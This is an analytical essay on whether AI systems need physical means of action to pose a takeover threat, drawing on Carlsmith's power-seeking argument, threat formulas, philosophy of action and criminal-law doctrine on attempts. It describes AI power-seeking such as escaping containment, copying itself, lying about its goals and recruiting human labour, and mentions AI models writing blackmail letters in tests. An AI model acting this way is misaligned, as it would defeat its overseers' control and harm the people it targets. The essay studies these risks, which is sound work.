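# Can an AI system threaten people without acting physically? The action requirement in AI takeover arguments

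## The takeover argument and the place of action in it

An AI takeover would be the lasting loss of human control over the future to AI systems, with or without human extinction. Some critics argue that a program in a data centre cannot hurt anyone, because it only computes, and harm requires action in the world. Defenders answer that people usually do harm by planning it and then using words, software and other people to carry it out. The objection is common enough that Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give separate replies to "AI Is Just Software" and "AI Has No Body".

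The critics' principle, which we can call the action requirement, is that an AI system can threaten people only if it can act. Hardly anyone denies its mildest form. Whether it weakens the takeover argument depends on how much a system must be able to do to count as able to act, and on which steps of the argument involve an AI system acting.

### Models, agents and misalignment

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a written reply. Developers train the model rather than writing its rules by hand. They run it on a very large set of examples and adjust the weights when the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey prepared with advice from more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system that people use. For example, GPT-5 is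 a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other applications.

On its own, an AI model returns one output for one input and stops. An agent is a system that selects and carries out steps toward a goal, using a representation of how the world works to predict what the steps will cause. Developers build agents by wrapping an AI model in further software, called scaffolding. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model writes a first step, such as a command to open a web page. The scaffolding runs the command and feeds the result back to the model, which uses it to write the next step. Tools such as a web browser let the agent act outside the conversation, and a memory store keeps notes from earlier steps for use in later ones. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Manus, an agent that searches the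 web, develops software and makes purchases online.

The model may produce nothing but text. In a chat window, a person reads that text, while in an agent, a program executes it, for example by sending an order or deleting a file.

A system is misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still acted competently, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses a narrower definition, in which behaviour is misaligned only if it is unintended and the fault lies in the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it mispredicted a share price has made a mistake,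 but its objectives may be fine. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and a mistake like the trading program's to an employee giving a bad presentation.

"Takeover" is close in meaning to several other terms. Bengio and colleagues write of loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, which could leave people alive and even prosperous but without any real say in civilisation's future. Takeover is closest to permanent disempowerment. It does not require a single machine to rule the world. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human rules the world now.

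### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and critics of the takeover argument still tend to focus on his version. His argument concerns systems with three properties.

The first property is advanced capability. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means that the system makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, guided by a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which means that this model is good enough for the system to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power. The system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use the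 answer in its planning. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

All six premises use the date 2070. Their short names come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a paper critical of the argument.

1. Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
2. Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
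3. Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they met in use, than to build ones that would do so and still look attractive to deploy.
4. Power-Seeking: some deployed systems do meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended ways, and the damage is high, on the order of a trillion dollars or more in total.
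5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith states each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(catastrophe by this route) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

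where each p is the probability of a premise given all those before it. He put p₁ at about 65% and the product at about 5%, which leaves roughly 8% for the other five factors together. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He calls the estimate highly unstable, and the exact figures matter less here than the shape. In a product, an objection that drives any one factor to zero takes the total with it. A critic who wants to use the action requirement therefore has to find only one premise that it defeats.

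According to the instrumental convergence hypothesis, power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner with a faulty objective will tend to seek it. Carlsmith illustrates this on a small scale with an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The trainers rewarded the players only for hiding or finding, but the players also learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because the team that controlled these objects tended to win.

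Thorstad objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he still would not rob a bank. The takeover argument requires agents so indifferent to the consequences that they would accept disempowering everyone to gain power, and he finds no good argument that developers will build such agents. He also notes critics who doubt that sufficiently powerful systems are feasible, and others who deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. The action requirement is a separate objection, because a critic can grant that a system has the skill and the worst goals imaginable and still ask how it would act on them.

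### Where the machine has to act

Incentives is a premise about the people who build and deploy AI systems. Catastrophe is a value judgement. Alignment Difficulty is about a disposition, meaning what a system would do if it received certain inputs, and a machine can have a disposition even if nobody has switched it on. Carlsmith distinguishes disposition from actual behaviour by calling a system fully aligned if it would not misbehave on any physically possible input, and practically aligned if it does not misbehave on the inputs it actually receives.

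The Power-Seeking premise moves from what AI systems would do to what deployed systems actually do. Carlsmith's examples include breaking out of a contained environment, making backup copies, getting hold of money, lying to people about their goals and causing people to do things for them. The trillion-dollar threshold applies to effects, so scheming that never leads to action could not meet it. The Disempowerment premise requires even more action, because by then people will be trying to stop the systems. Carlsmith warns that the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial", especially on a large scale.

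One of Carlsmith's examples shows that action alone is not enough for a takeover either. An AI system runs an electrical grid that serves two towns, and a fault in its objectives leads it to send electricity only to town A in certain storms. The system controls physical machinery and may seriously harm the people of town B. But it does not try to gain or keep power, so engineers can take it off the grid, and Carlsmith does not see it as a threat to humanity's whole future.

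Action also enters the argument before Power-Seeking, in the definition of agentic planning. Carlsmith's planners "make and execute plans". He explicitly excludes systems that only generate plans, such as a text predictor asked for an excellent business plan, unless the system chooses its output to promote its own objectives. The objection that a plan is not yet an action therefore doesn't undermine his argument, which concerns systems that also carry out their plans.

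The action involved is minimal, though. Carlsmith doesn't assume that the system has any particular opportunities to act in the world, and he allows that one which can only answer questions may qualify. He also counts AlphaGo as an agentic planner, although it only executes moves in a game. "Executing" here means little more than selecting outputs because of what they will bring about. A planner in this sense could run inside a sealed computer, with its outputs reaching no person or machine, so Possibility could be true even if the system were harmless. The argument connects the system to the outside world through the word "deployed", which appears in Incentives and Power-Seeking.

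### Three versions of the requirement

Critics who say that a machine must be able to act may have any of three claims in mind:

- The channel requirement, the weakest, is that the system's output must be able to change something outside it, by any route, including a reader who follows its advice.
- The effector requirement is that the system must itself control mechanisms that act on the physical world, such as a robot arm or a valve.
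- The self-sufficiency requirement, the strongest, is that the system must be able to keep running, and keep control, without human labour.

The choice matters because each one blocks the argument at a different premise.

The channel requirement bears on the Incentives premise. A system has no channel only if nobody has put it to use, so a critic who relies on this version of the action requirement has to expect people to build very capable systems and then leave them sealed. Carlsmith thinks the incentive to use them would be strong. He imagines contained, highly intelligent chimpanzees who could rapidly design a vaccine during a pandemic, and doubts that everyone would refuse their help. There is near agreement on the requirement itself. Sienicki and Sienicki list access among the conditions for catastrophe by an autonomous system. Bengio and colleagues hold that loss of control would require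 sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. In their account, that environment includes access, meaning the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, and permissions, such as authority to run code or move money.

If the effector requirement were true, the argument would fail at Power-Seeking, because a system without machinery of its own could not do damage on the scale that premise describes. But Carlsmith's threshold for damage is a sum of money, and theft or software sabotage can cause large financial losses without moving any object. A critic might reply that financial loss is not the kind of harm at issue and object to Disempowerment instead. However, Carlsmith's list of routes to power includes human labour, which a system might obtain by payment, persuasion or coercion, as well as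 effectors such as automated factories, vehicles and weapons.

Self-sufficiency matters for the word "permanently" in Disempowerment. Someone who holds this version can accept that an AI system might do terrible harm, and deny only that its control would last while power stations and chip factories still depend on human workers. Their objection is a reason to discount takeover, but not the trillion dollars of damage.

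### Agents in use in late 2026

Carlsmith was writing about future machines, but as of late 2026 some products on the market meet the weakest version of the requirement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents, including chat products with tools, browser agents and agents for businesses. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes incidents involving AI agents as mounting.

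Many of these agents act under a person's name. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports data from the firm Nudge Security's own customers. Among organisations with any agents, the median had seven. The agents often ran on the credentials of the employee who set them up, so an agent that a sales manager builds can reach whatever the manager can, and the logs show the manager's name whether the manager or the agent acted.

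Companies are more cautious about what they would allow. In November 2026 the research and news firm PYMNTS found that 89% of large US companies use agentic AI, but that 78% would limit agents to reading company directories and only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. The two sets of figures are compatible because one covers what executives would permit and the other covers what agents can reach with a borrowed login. An agent with an employee's login to company systems satisfies the channel requirement. It usually has no robot arm, and it depends on people to keep its servers running, so any reassurance about such products has to come from the effector or self-sufficiency requirement.

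## What counts as a threat and what counts as an action

"Threat" and "action" each have several meanings. Under some of them, "no threat without action" is true of everything, including rivers and guns, while under others a single counterexample refutes it. The claim sounds like common sense partly because it is easy to switch between these meanings.

### Three senses of "threat"

A threat can be a standing danger, something able and liable to cause harm whether or not it has begun to, such as a cracked dam. It can also be an attempt under way, where someone has started to carry out the harm, or an uttered threat, a statement that harm will follow unless someone complies.

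Nuclear analysts have good reason to distinguish serious threats from allusions and symbolic gestures. The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, accepts one of them as serious. That one came in September 2022, when Ukraine was routing Russian forces and President Putin said that Russia would use all the weapons it had. American intelligence, which had also intercepted Russian military communications, put the chance of nuclear use at up to 50% if Russian lines failed dramatically and control of Crimea was in doubt. Most of the others were allusions to Russia's nuclear strength or symbolic gestures that involved no change in the readiness of its forces.

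A danger can also exist without a stated threat. Perkovich calls deployed arsenals inherently dangerous because a technical failure or a false warning could set them off, and he notes that Russia or the United States could launch within minutes without threatening to first. A government that intended to strike would probably hide its preparations, so the most serious attempt might come without a stated threat.

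Conversely, someone can make a threat without having the means to carry it out. In *People v. Croutch* (2013), a California case excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, the defendant argued that no armed officer would reasonably fear a suspect who was physically unable to carry out his threat when he made it. The court held that the crime does not require immediate ability when the threat depends on a future event.

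The takeover argument is mainly about standing danger, which can exist before any AI system tries to seize power. A critic who points out that no system has tried is answering a claim about attempts, and the danger may be just as large even if the critic is right.

### Singer's formula and the missing term

Security analysts have a stock formula for threats, threat = capability × intent. Greenhough (2016), in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, where it reads:

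Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Singer's equation relates a perception to two estimates, so it describes how an observer judges an opponent. The shorter version drops these qualifiers and becomes a claim about the opponent. Intent has no unit of measurement, and the multiplication means only that there is no threat if either factor is zero. The political scientist Richard Betts illustrated this in 1998 with Britain and France, whose submarine missiles could destroy several dozen American cities. American warning officers spend no time worrying about these missiles because nobody in London or Paris intends to fire them.

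A sealed system that has a lethal plan and strongly wants to carry it out has high intent, but its capability depends on what the word means. Sherman Kent, a leading American intelligence analyst during the Cold War, complained that analysts used "capability" for three different things: a feasible course of action, a raw strength, and a talent or ability. The sealed system may have all the talent an attack requires but no feasible course of action. Under Singer's formula, it is a large threat if capability means talent and no threat if capability means a feasible course of action.

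This ambiguity mattered little in 1958, because Singer was writing about nuclear-armed states that had ways of reaching their targets. But his remedy depends on the distinction. As Greenhough recounts, he proposed that governments hand their weapons to the United Nations instead of dismantling them. The weapons and the knowledge of how to use them would still have existed, but the governments would have lost access to the weapons.

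Some later analysts write the missing factor into the formula:

Threat = Intent × Capability × Opportunity

Opportunity here means a time and circumstances in which the actor can reach the target. The trade publication SecurityWeek applies the same "threat triangle" to computer security. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 392* (2019), on the use of deadly force by police, also relies on it. In the wording reproduced by the San Diego Sheriff (2019), a threat to kill or badly injure someone is imminent if the suspect seems, to a reasonable officer, to have the "present ability, opportunity, and apparent intent" to carry it out at once. A fear of future harm, however great, is not enough. Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, in *How Do You Assess Your Organization’s Cyber Threat Level?*, instead use targeting as their third factor. But the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues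 set for loss of control match the triangle, with propensity in place of intent.

The action requirement is a claim about the opportunity term. A critic can give a machine the highest possible scores for intent and talent, and the product will still be zero if opportunity is zero. However, talent can increase opportunity. Someone who can pick locks has more opportunities to burgle than someone who can't, and a system that is good at hacking or persuasion may be able to turn a small opportunity into a larger one. The critic's conclusion therefore holds only if no amount of skill could raise opportunity above zero.

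The formula also fails for hazards, although it works for hostile actors. A cracked dam has no intent, so the product is zero, but the people living below it are right to worry.

### Three senses of "action"

Bodily movement is the narrowest definition of "action", and a poor one even for people. The objection that an AI system has no body relies on it. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg moves, but the patient hasn't done anything. A lifeguard who deliberately stays in the chair while someone drowns has done something without moving. In his essay "Agency" (1971), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that, strictly speaking, we only ever move our bodies, and the rest is up to nature. But he had to stretch "movement" to cover standing still, and even mental acts such as deciding and computing. A definition that broad gives little support to a critic who wants to distinguish computing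 from acting.

Philosophers more often start from what people do intentionally. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe calls an action intentional if we can ask "Why?" about it in the sense that asks for the person's reasons. In her best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house's supply. He moves his arm, works the pump, fills the tank and poisons the people inside, and Anscombe treats these as four descriptions of one action. In Davidson's example, a person flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. The person does alert the prowler, but not intentionally.

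Saying that an AI system "only produces text" may be accurate in the same way as saying that the man at the pump "only moved his arm". Both describe the start of a causal chain and leave open what happens at the end. A critic can fairly reply that a pump is a mechanism, whereas text often has an effect only if a reader acts on it, and the reader may refuse. This difference matters a great deal for blame, since we say that the hired killer, not the client, fired the shot, but it affects the danger only to the extent that readers do refuse.

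Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can have intentions in Anscombe's sense. Carlsmith's premises do not depend on the answer, because a system can meet his definition of an agentic planner without having such intentions.

In the broadest sense, an "action" is any output with effects. A thermostat acts in this sense when it switches on the heating, and so does a spreadsheet whose faulty total leads a company to dismiss someone.

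### Orders, promises and threats

People do many things by talking. In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin argued that many sentences that look like statements do something other than report facts. Someone who says "I promise to meet you tomorrow" makes a promise rather than describing one. Philosophers call such acts speech acts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates how the same words can perform different ones. "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat. Someone with the right authority can make a person treasurer by saying "You are now Treasurer of the Corporation."

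A speech act misfires when its conditions aren't met. A bystander can't name a ship by announcing a name, and a bet isn't made until the other side accepts it. An AI system holds no office, so strictly speaking it may be unable to appoint a treasurer or order a payment. But an agent running on a sales manager's login can still send a message that gives such an order, and a colleague who thinks the manager sent it may well comply.

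Another objection is that a speech act requires a speaker who means something. In the encyclopedia's example, a sleeper who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" has promised nothing. Perhaps language models are always in the sleeper's position, and nothing they produce is really an order or a threat. Their output would then not be an intentional action, but it would still have effects. The clerk who takes the message for an order sends the money, and a computer executes a valid command whether or not anybody meant anything by it.

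Uttered threats do harm indirectly, through what the target gives up in response. The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten force as well as to use it, although, as Reichberg and Syse note in *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, threats cause no direct and tangible harm by themselves. A threat also has to reach its target to have this effect, and sometimes it doesn't. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1986–87, Perkovich writes, a leader of Pakistan's nuclear programme told an Indian journalist that his country would use the bomb if its existence was at stake. The journalist spent several weeks looking for a higher bid for the interview, so the warning came out long after the speaker had intended.

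### Where the slogan is true

"Without action" could mean that nothing has happened yet or that nothing can happen. On the first reading, the slogan is false of standing dangers, which by definition can exist before they cause any harm. The table therefore uses the second reading, as does the action requirement. On this reading, a thing can pose this kind of threat only if it is capable of this kind of action.

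| | Bodily movement | Intentional doing | Output with effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing danger | False: a loaded gun has no limbs to move | False: a gun intends nothing | Nearly trivial: what can affect nothing can hardly hurt anyone |
| Attempt under way | False if software can carry out a plan | True by definition: to attempt something is to act on an intention | Trivial for any attempt that could succeed |
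| Uttered threat | False: a program can send a letter | True if the sender must mean it, false if the reader need only take it as a threat | Trivial for any threat that reaches its target |

Attempts require intentional action, but standing dangers don't. Much of the slogan's appeal seems to come from taking what is true of attempts, in the middle cell, and applying it to standing dangers, in the row above. The bodily version, in the left-hand column, appeals because it is nearly right for people. A human being who couldn't move a muscle would find it very hard to hurt anyone, and all our experience of deliberate harm before computers came from people. But a computer can produce output without muscles, which a person needs even to speak.

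### Hard cases

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an AI system on its owner's servers to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Such a boss is a constant danger, and his attempt to kill someone begins when he tells a visitor whom to kill. He has a body, but he can't use it to reach his victim because he is locked up. He also depends on his captors for food, heating and medical care. Prison authorities who want to stop him restrict his visits, calls and letters. The comparison has limits, because he usually built his organisation while he was free, and his men know what happens to people who disobey. Whether an AI system could gain followers while confined to its owner's servers is a separate question.

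The boss at least moves his lips, but a person can be a threat without moving at all. Suppose a brilliant military strategist is totally paralyzed, and an interpreter reads her answers from a brain implant and passes them to an army. The enemy would be foolish to ignore her. If the interpreter leaves and nobody else can read the implant, she stops being a threat, even though her mind and plans haven't changed. The interpreter could also refuse to pass on an order or quietly change it, so her power is only as reliable as the interpreter.

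A loaded gun left unattended on a kitchen table has no intentions and does nothing, but it is dangerous because a child might pick it up. The gun can lead to harm through someone else's action. If it were in a safe that nobody could open, it would be no danger to the child.

The harm threatened in a blackmail letter may itself be only an act of communication. For example, the sender may demand money and threaten to publish photographs, which may not exist. If the recipient believes the letter and pays, the sender has gained money and done harm with a page of text. AI models can write such letters and have done so in tests. If the letter never arrives, it achieves nothing, whatever the sender intended.

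The remaining case, a sealed system with a lethal plan, is like the strategist without an interpreter. The critics are right that it threatens nobody as long as it really is sealed, but it may not stay that way. If an engineer will connect the machine to a network next month, people have reason to worry today, just as they would about a prisoner who is due for release. And if someone reads the plan out of curiosity, the system has produced an output and so was not sealed.

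### The requirements in exact form

These cases make it possible to state the three versions of the action requirement more precisely.

- Channel requirement: a system can threaten people over a given period only if, at some point in that period, its output can change something outside it. Any route counts, including a connection that somebody opens later.
- Effector requirement: a system can threaten people only if it controls mechanisms that act on the physical world on its instructions, without any person having to go along. People are not effectors, however obedient they are. Machinery that the system takes over by hacking counts from the moment it gains control.
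- Self-sufficiency requirement: a system can threaten people only if it could keep running, and keep whatever control it had gained, without human labour of any kind.

If obedient people counted as effectors, the crime boss would have plenty, and the effector requirement would be hard to tell apart from the channel requirement. Each version is also stricter than the one before it, because a system with effectors already has a channel, and a system that could do without human labour would need effectors to repair itself.

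The channel requirement is almost a truism. The exceptions are cases where a sealed server catches fire, or where a government that fears a rival's sealed system bombs the building it is in. Both would harm people, but not through the system's output. Apart from such cases, denying the requirement would mean holding that a machine can hurt people by computing even when its results affect nothing else. Defenders of the takeover argument don't hold that, so they can accept the requirement without weakening their argument.

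The other two versions are substantive, and critics often conflate them. *Memetic Judo #2*, an essay written to answer the objection, gives a typical statement of it. The imagined critic first says that an AI system without a robot body has few ways of affecting the world, which is the effector requirement. The critic then takes comfort in the system's dependence on people to maintain its servers and power supply, which is much closer to the self-sufficiency requirement. A system that controlled a hundred robots would meet the first requirement but might still need people to keep the electricity on.

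The essay credits Karl von Wendt with the reply that if an AI could not change the world much without a body, neither could a human dictator, who cannot invade a country on his own. The dictator, like the crime boss, is dangerous without meeting either of the stronger requirements, so neither requirement holds for threats in general, though either might still hold for machines. Soldiers obey a dictator for pay, out of loyalty or because they fear other soldiers. A critic could argue that people would not obey an AI system for any of these reasons, or would stop once they learned what they were working for. That is a claim about how people behave, and the principle that harm requires action does not support it.

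## Whether intentions and plans are harmless until carried out

A critic can accept that the crime boss and the paralyzed strategist are dangerous and still point out that both of them give orders. Before the first order, there was only a thought. People drop many of the plans they make, and the dropped ones usually hurt nobody. Applied to machines, this becomes a short argument:

1. Intentions and plans are internal states of whoever or whatever has them.
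2. Internal states harm no one.
3. Therefore, a machine that merely intends or plans harm is no threat.

Lawyers have long discussed a similar view about people. In 1962, the legal writer P.J. Fitzgerald reported that mere thoughts and intentions are commonly considered too harmless to justify punishment (quoted in Mendlow, *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?*, 2018).

The argument is invalid as it stands, because its second premise is about harm and its conclusion is about threats, and something can be a threat before it has harmed anyone. For example, the timer setting inside a bomb is an internal state that endangers people even though it harms no one while the timer runs.

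The word "merely" has the same ambiguity as "without action", so it doesn't rescue the conclusion. If it means that the machine will never do anything except plan, the argument assumes what the two sides disagree about. If it means only that the machine hasn't acted so far, we need to know how much an intention or a plan raises the probability of harm. The increase depends on the machine's situation and is sometimes zero.

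### Whether a machine can intend anything

Some critics make a more basic objection, that machines have no intentions. They argue that people who talk about what an AI system "wants" are projecting human psychology onto a calculation. Mueller, a critic of takeover arguments, made this charge of anthropomorphism in 2025. If they are right, it makes no more sense to worry about an AI system's intentions than about a storm's.

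Defenders of the takeover argument can agree with part of this. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that people are tempted to credit a system with ambition, fear or resentment when it plans or negotiates, and that these words distract from the causes of its behaviour. They define agency by how a deployed system selects and executes actions in pursuit of a task, which they say requires neither consciousness nor human-like intention.

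Philosophers call such a definition functional because it identifies a state by its causes and effects and leaves aside what, if anything, it is like to be in that state. For example, an opponent can better predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it will protect its king, without deciding whether the program wants to win. Similarly, if a travel agent program finds that the best flight is full, we can expect it to look for another one. In this sense, a system has a goal to the extent that it would change its steps to reach the same result in different circumstances. It has a plan to the extent that a stored representation of future steps controls what it does next. A storm has neither, since it doesn't try another route when a sea wall stops the water. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning is also functional.

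A functional account of intention is enough for an engineer who needs to predict what a system will do. It may not be enough for blame, because a jury has to decide whether the defendant meant to do it.

Under the functional account, critics can also test whether a system has a goal. Researchers can block the system's usual route to a result and see whether it finds another. If a language model writes an elaborate scheme in one conversation but shows no trace of it in the next, even when it has a chance to carry the scheme out, the scheme is little help in predicting the model's later behaviour, and it would be a mistake to call it the model's intention. The anthropomorphism objection therefore doesn't show that machines can't have goals in the sense that matters here, but it does give a reason to check how stable a particular system's goals are before using them to make predictions.

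### Plans considered, adopted and begun

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that people settle in advance what they will do, then use the plan to guide and coordinate their later conduct. This is why he thinks an intention is more than a strong desire combined with some beliefs. For example, he can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even if he knows he can't do both. But it would be irrational for him to intend both, because the two intentions can't fit into one plan that he believes he can carry out.

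Plans are also usually incomplete. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which shape a person's further reasoning. Someone who has settled on a trip to Rome in May still has to find a flight and a hotel, and the plan gives them a reason to start looking. An intention is a commitment in this sense, but it does not guarantee the action. Bratman notes that he may intend to start his car and fail.

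Bratman also points out that "plan" is ambiguous. It can mean an abstract structure, roughly a list of what to do in which circumstances, that any number of people could use. It can also mean the state of mind of a person who has that plan. A novel can contain a plan for a bank robbery, in the abstract sense, without anyone intending to carry it out.

A plan can be considered, adopted or begun. Someone considers a plan while they are thinking about it but haven't settled on it, adopts it when they decide to carry it out, and begins it when they start to do so. Mendlow quotes the legal philosopher R.A. Duff, who observes that fantasies and contemplation can be complete without any action, whereas a decision is frustrated if no action follows.

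A capable planner considers many plans that it never adopts. A chess program examines lines of play in which it loses its queen so that it can avoid them. Similarly, a system that could not represent a harmful plan might be unable to recognise and reject one. The fact that an AI system has considered a harmful plan is therefore weak evidence that it will carry it out.

Suppose an AI agent's model writes a list of steps and the scaffolding stores it. If the list never affects a later command, the agent has only considered the plan, but if the list controls the commands, the agent has adopted it. Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point that the important difference lies in the connection between deliberation and execution, together with the authority that people delegate to the system.

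Some philosophers would reject the critics' first premise and say that an intention isn't an internal state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a view, associated with Michael Thompson among others, on which someone who intends to do a thing is already in the process of doing it. We can say today that Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday, even if he hasn't taken any steps yet. On this view, an unexecuted intention is the earliest phase of an action. But the view has trouble with someone who buys flour and eggs to bake with and doesn't turn on the oven until the following week, because buying the ingredients looks like preparation and the baking seems to start later. Someone who intends to blink at three o'clock tomorrow is also a problem for the view, since there is nothing to prepare. Defenders of the takeover argument don't need such a strong theory,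 only the claim that agents that adopt plans tend to begin them.

### Planning as the first step toward action

Most defenders would dispute the second premise instead. They would reply that planning is the first step toward action, so an intention to do harm makes the harm more likely. Not every mental state has this effect. Mendlow gives the example of believing that there is water in his cup, which won't lead him to do anything unless he also wants or intends to drink.

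An intention to kill is different from a wish to see an enemy dead, which many people may have had at some point. Mendlow argues that someone who intends to kill is committed to watching for an opportunity, taking it when practicable, and avoiding anything that would make the killing impossible. He adds that forming intentions would be pointless if they didn't generally make the action more likely. And if no intention to kill were more than slightly dangerous, it would be irrational to fear someone just because they intended to kill you, which is hard to believe.

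According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher George Wilson denied that anyone ever purely intends (intends to do something without yet doing anything toward it), because a person who seems to be doing nothing may be watching for opportunities or waiting for the right time. For example, someone who plans to get into a building will try its doors, whereas someone who only wishes to get in might find an unlocked one by chance.

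One objection is that people can always change their minds. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue that would-be criminals are not culpable until they unleash a risk they no longer fully control. Mendlow replies that abandoning an intention isn't as simple as flipping a switch. He compares forming an intention to kill with acquiring a deadly weapon and storing it safely, or with taking the nuclear launch codes. In each case the risk stays under one person's control, but other people have good reason to object.

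The charge of anthropomorphism is more damaging here than it was earlier. Part of Mendlow's evidence that intentions persist comes from human psychology. People are less likely to reconsider a decision the more they have invested in it, they remember past decisions as better justified than they were, and they give too much weight to evidence that supports what they already think. We can't assume that an AI agent has these biases. Its plan may persist instead because the scaffolding keeps feeding the same stored notes back to the model. An operator who finds the notes can delete them, which may be much easier than talking a person out of a murder. But if the goal comes from the model's training rather than the notes, the agent may write a similar plan in the next session. How much an adopted plan raises the risk therefore depends on how the system is built.

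The reply also depends on the planner having some way to act. Mendlow says that a lethal intention could be at least as dangerous as reckless driving or possessing volatile explosives, but he is talking about a competent person who has the means to kill. He thinks that an intention can still wrong its target when it creates no appreciable risk, but that is a claim about morality, and he and the critics who hold the channel requirement agree about danger.

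### Preparation and attempt in criminal law

Critics can find some support in criminal law, which generally does not punish people for an intention alone and often doesn't punish first preparations either. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for criminal statutes that the institute adopted in 1962, had influenced the codes of 34 US states by the mid-1980s.

Under section 5.01 of the Code, a person who has not finished carrying out a crime is guilty of attempting it only after taking "a substantial step in a course of conduct planned to culminate in" the crime. The step must also strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. Steps that can count include lying in wait for the victim, scouting the place, breaking into a building, possessing materials that have no lawful use in the circumstances, and asking an innocent person to carry out part of the crime.

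Much of what people do to prepare for a crime does not count as attempting it. In *Embarking on a Crime* (2014), the philosopher Sarah Paul discusses a man who buys rat poison intending to poison someone but does nothing more with it. She holds that he has not yet attempted to poison anyone. Another of her examples, taken from the legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe, is a bank robber who eats an extra bowl of cereal on the morning of the robbery to build up his strength. Even a dramatic act can count as preparation. In the English case *R v Gullefer* (1990), a man climbed onto a greyhound track so that the organisers would cancel the race and return his bet. The court held that he had not yet "embarked upon the crime proper".

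Conspiracy requires less than a substantial step. Under section 5.03, two people who agree to commit a crime can be guilty as soon as either of them does any overt act in pursuit of it. For felonies of the first or second degree, the agreement alone is enough. Solicitation, which means asking someone else to commit a crime, is an offence even if the message never arrives. So for some of the most serious crimes, a person can become guilty just by communicating.

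AI agents are hard to place in these categories because they often have to act in order to plan. A burglar can spend a week planning a break-in without leaving home, but an agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one. If it needs to know which servers it can reach, it may have to try them. When it scans a company's network for weak passwords, the scan is part of its planning, but it also closely resembles scouting the scene of a crime. A connected agent may therefore adopt a plan and, very soon afterward, take a step that would count as substantial if a person took it.

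### Why the legal line comes late

The law requires a substantial step before punishing a plan, even if planning can be very dangerous. The usual reasons for this requirement have little to do with how likely the plan is to succeed.

One argument against punishing thought appeals to liberty. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen wrote that if every improper thought were a crime, "all mankind would be criminals". H.L.A. Hart, a leading legal philosopher of the twentieth century, added that searching for people with criminal intentions they had not acted on would require vast intrusions into private life. Mendlow finds these arguments insufficient, because a state could punish only the rare thought that is dangerous, wicked and provable, just as it punishes only some wrongful acts. He argues instead that punishing thought is wrong because it is an indirect form of mind control and violates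 a person's right to mental integrity. He still accepts that some intentions are as dangerous as conduct that we punish without hesitation.

Another reason is that intent is hard to prove. Yaffe suggests that a jury could never be certain why the robber ate his cereal. The official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal Attempt*, a statute based on the Model Penal Code, similarly explains that requiring strong corroboration keeps police and juries from treating ambiguous conduct as an attempt.

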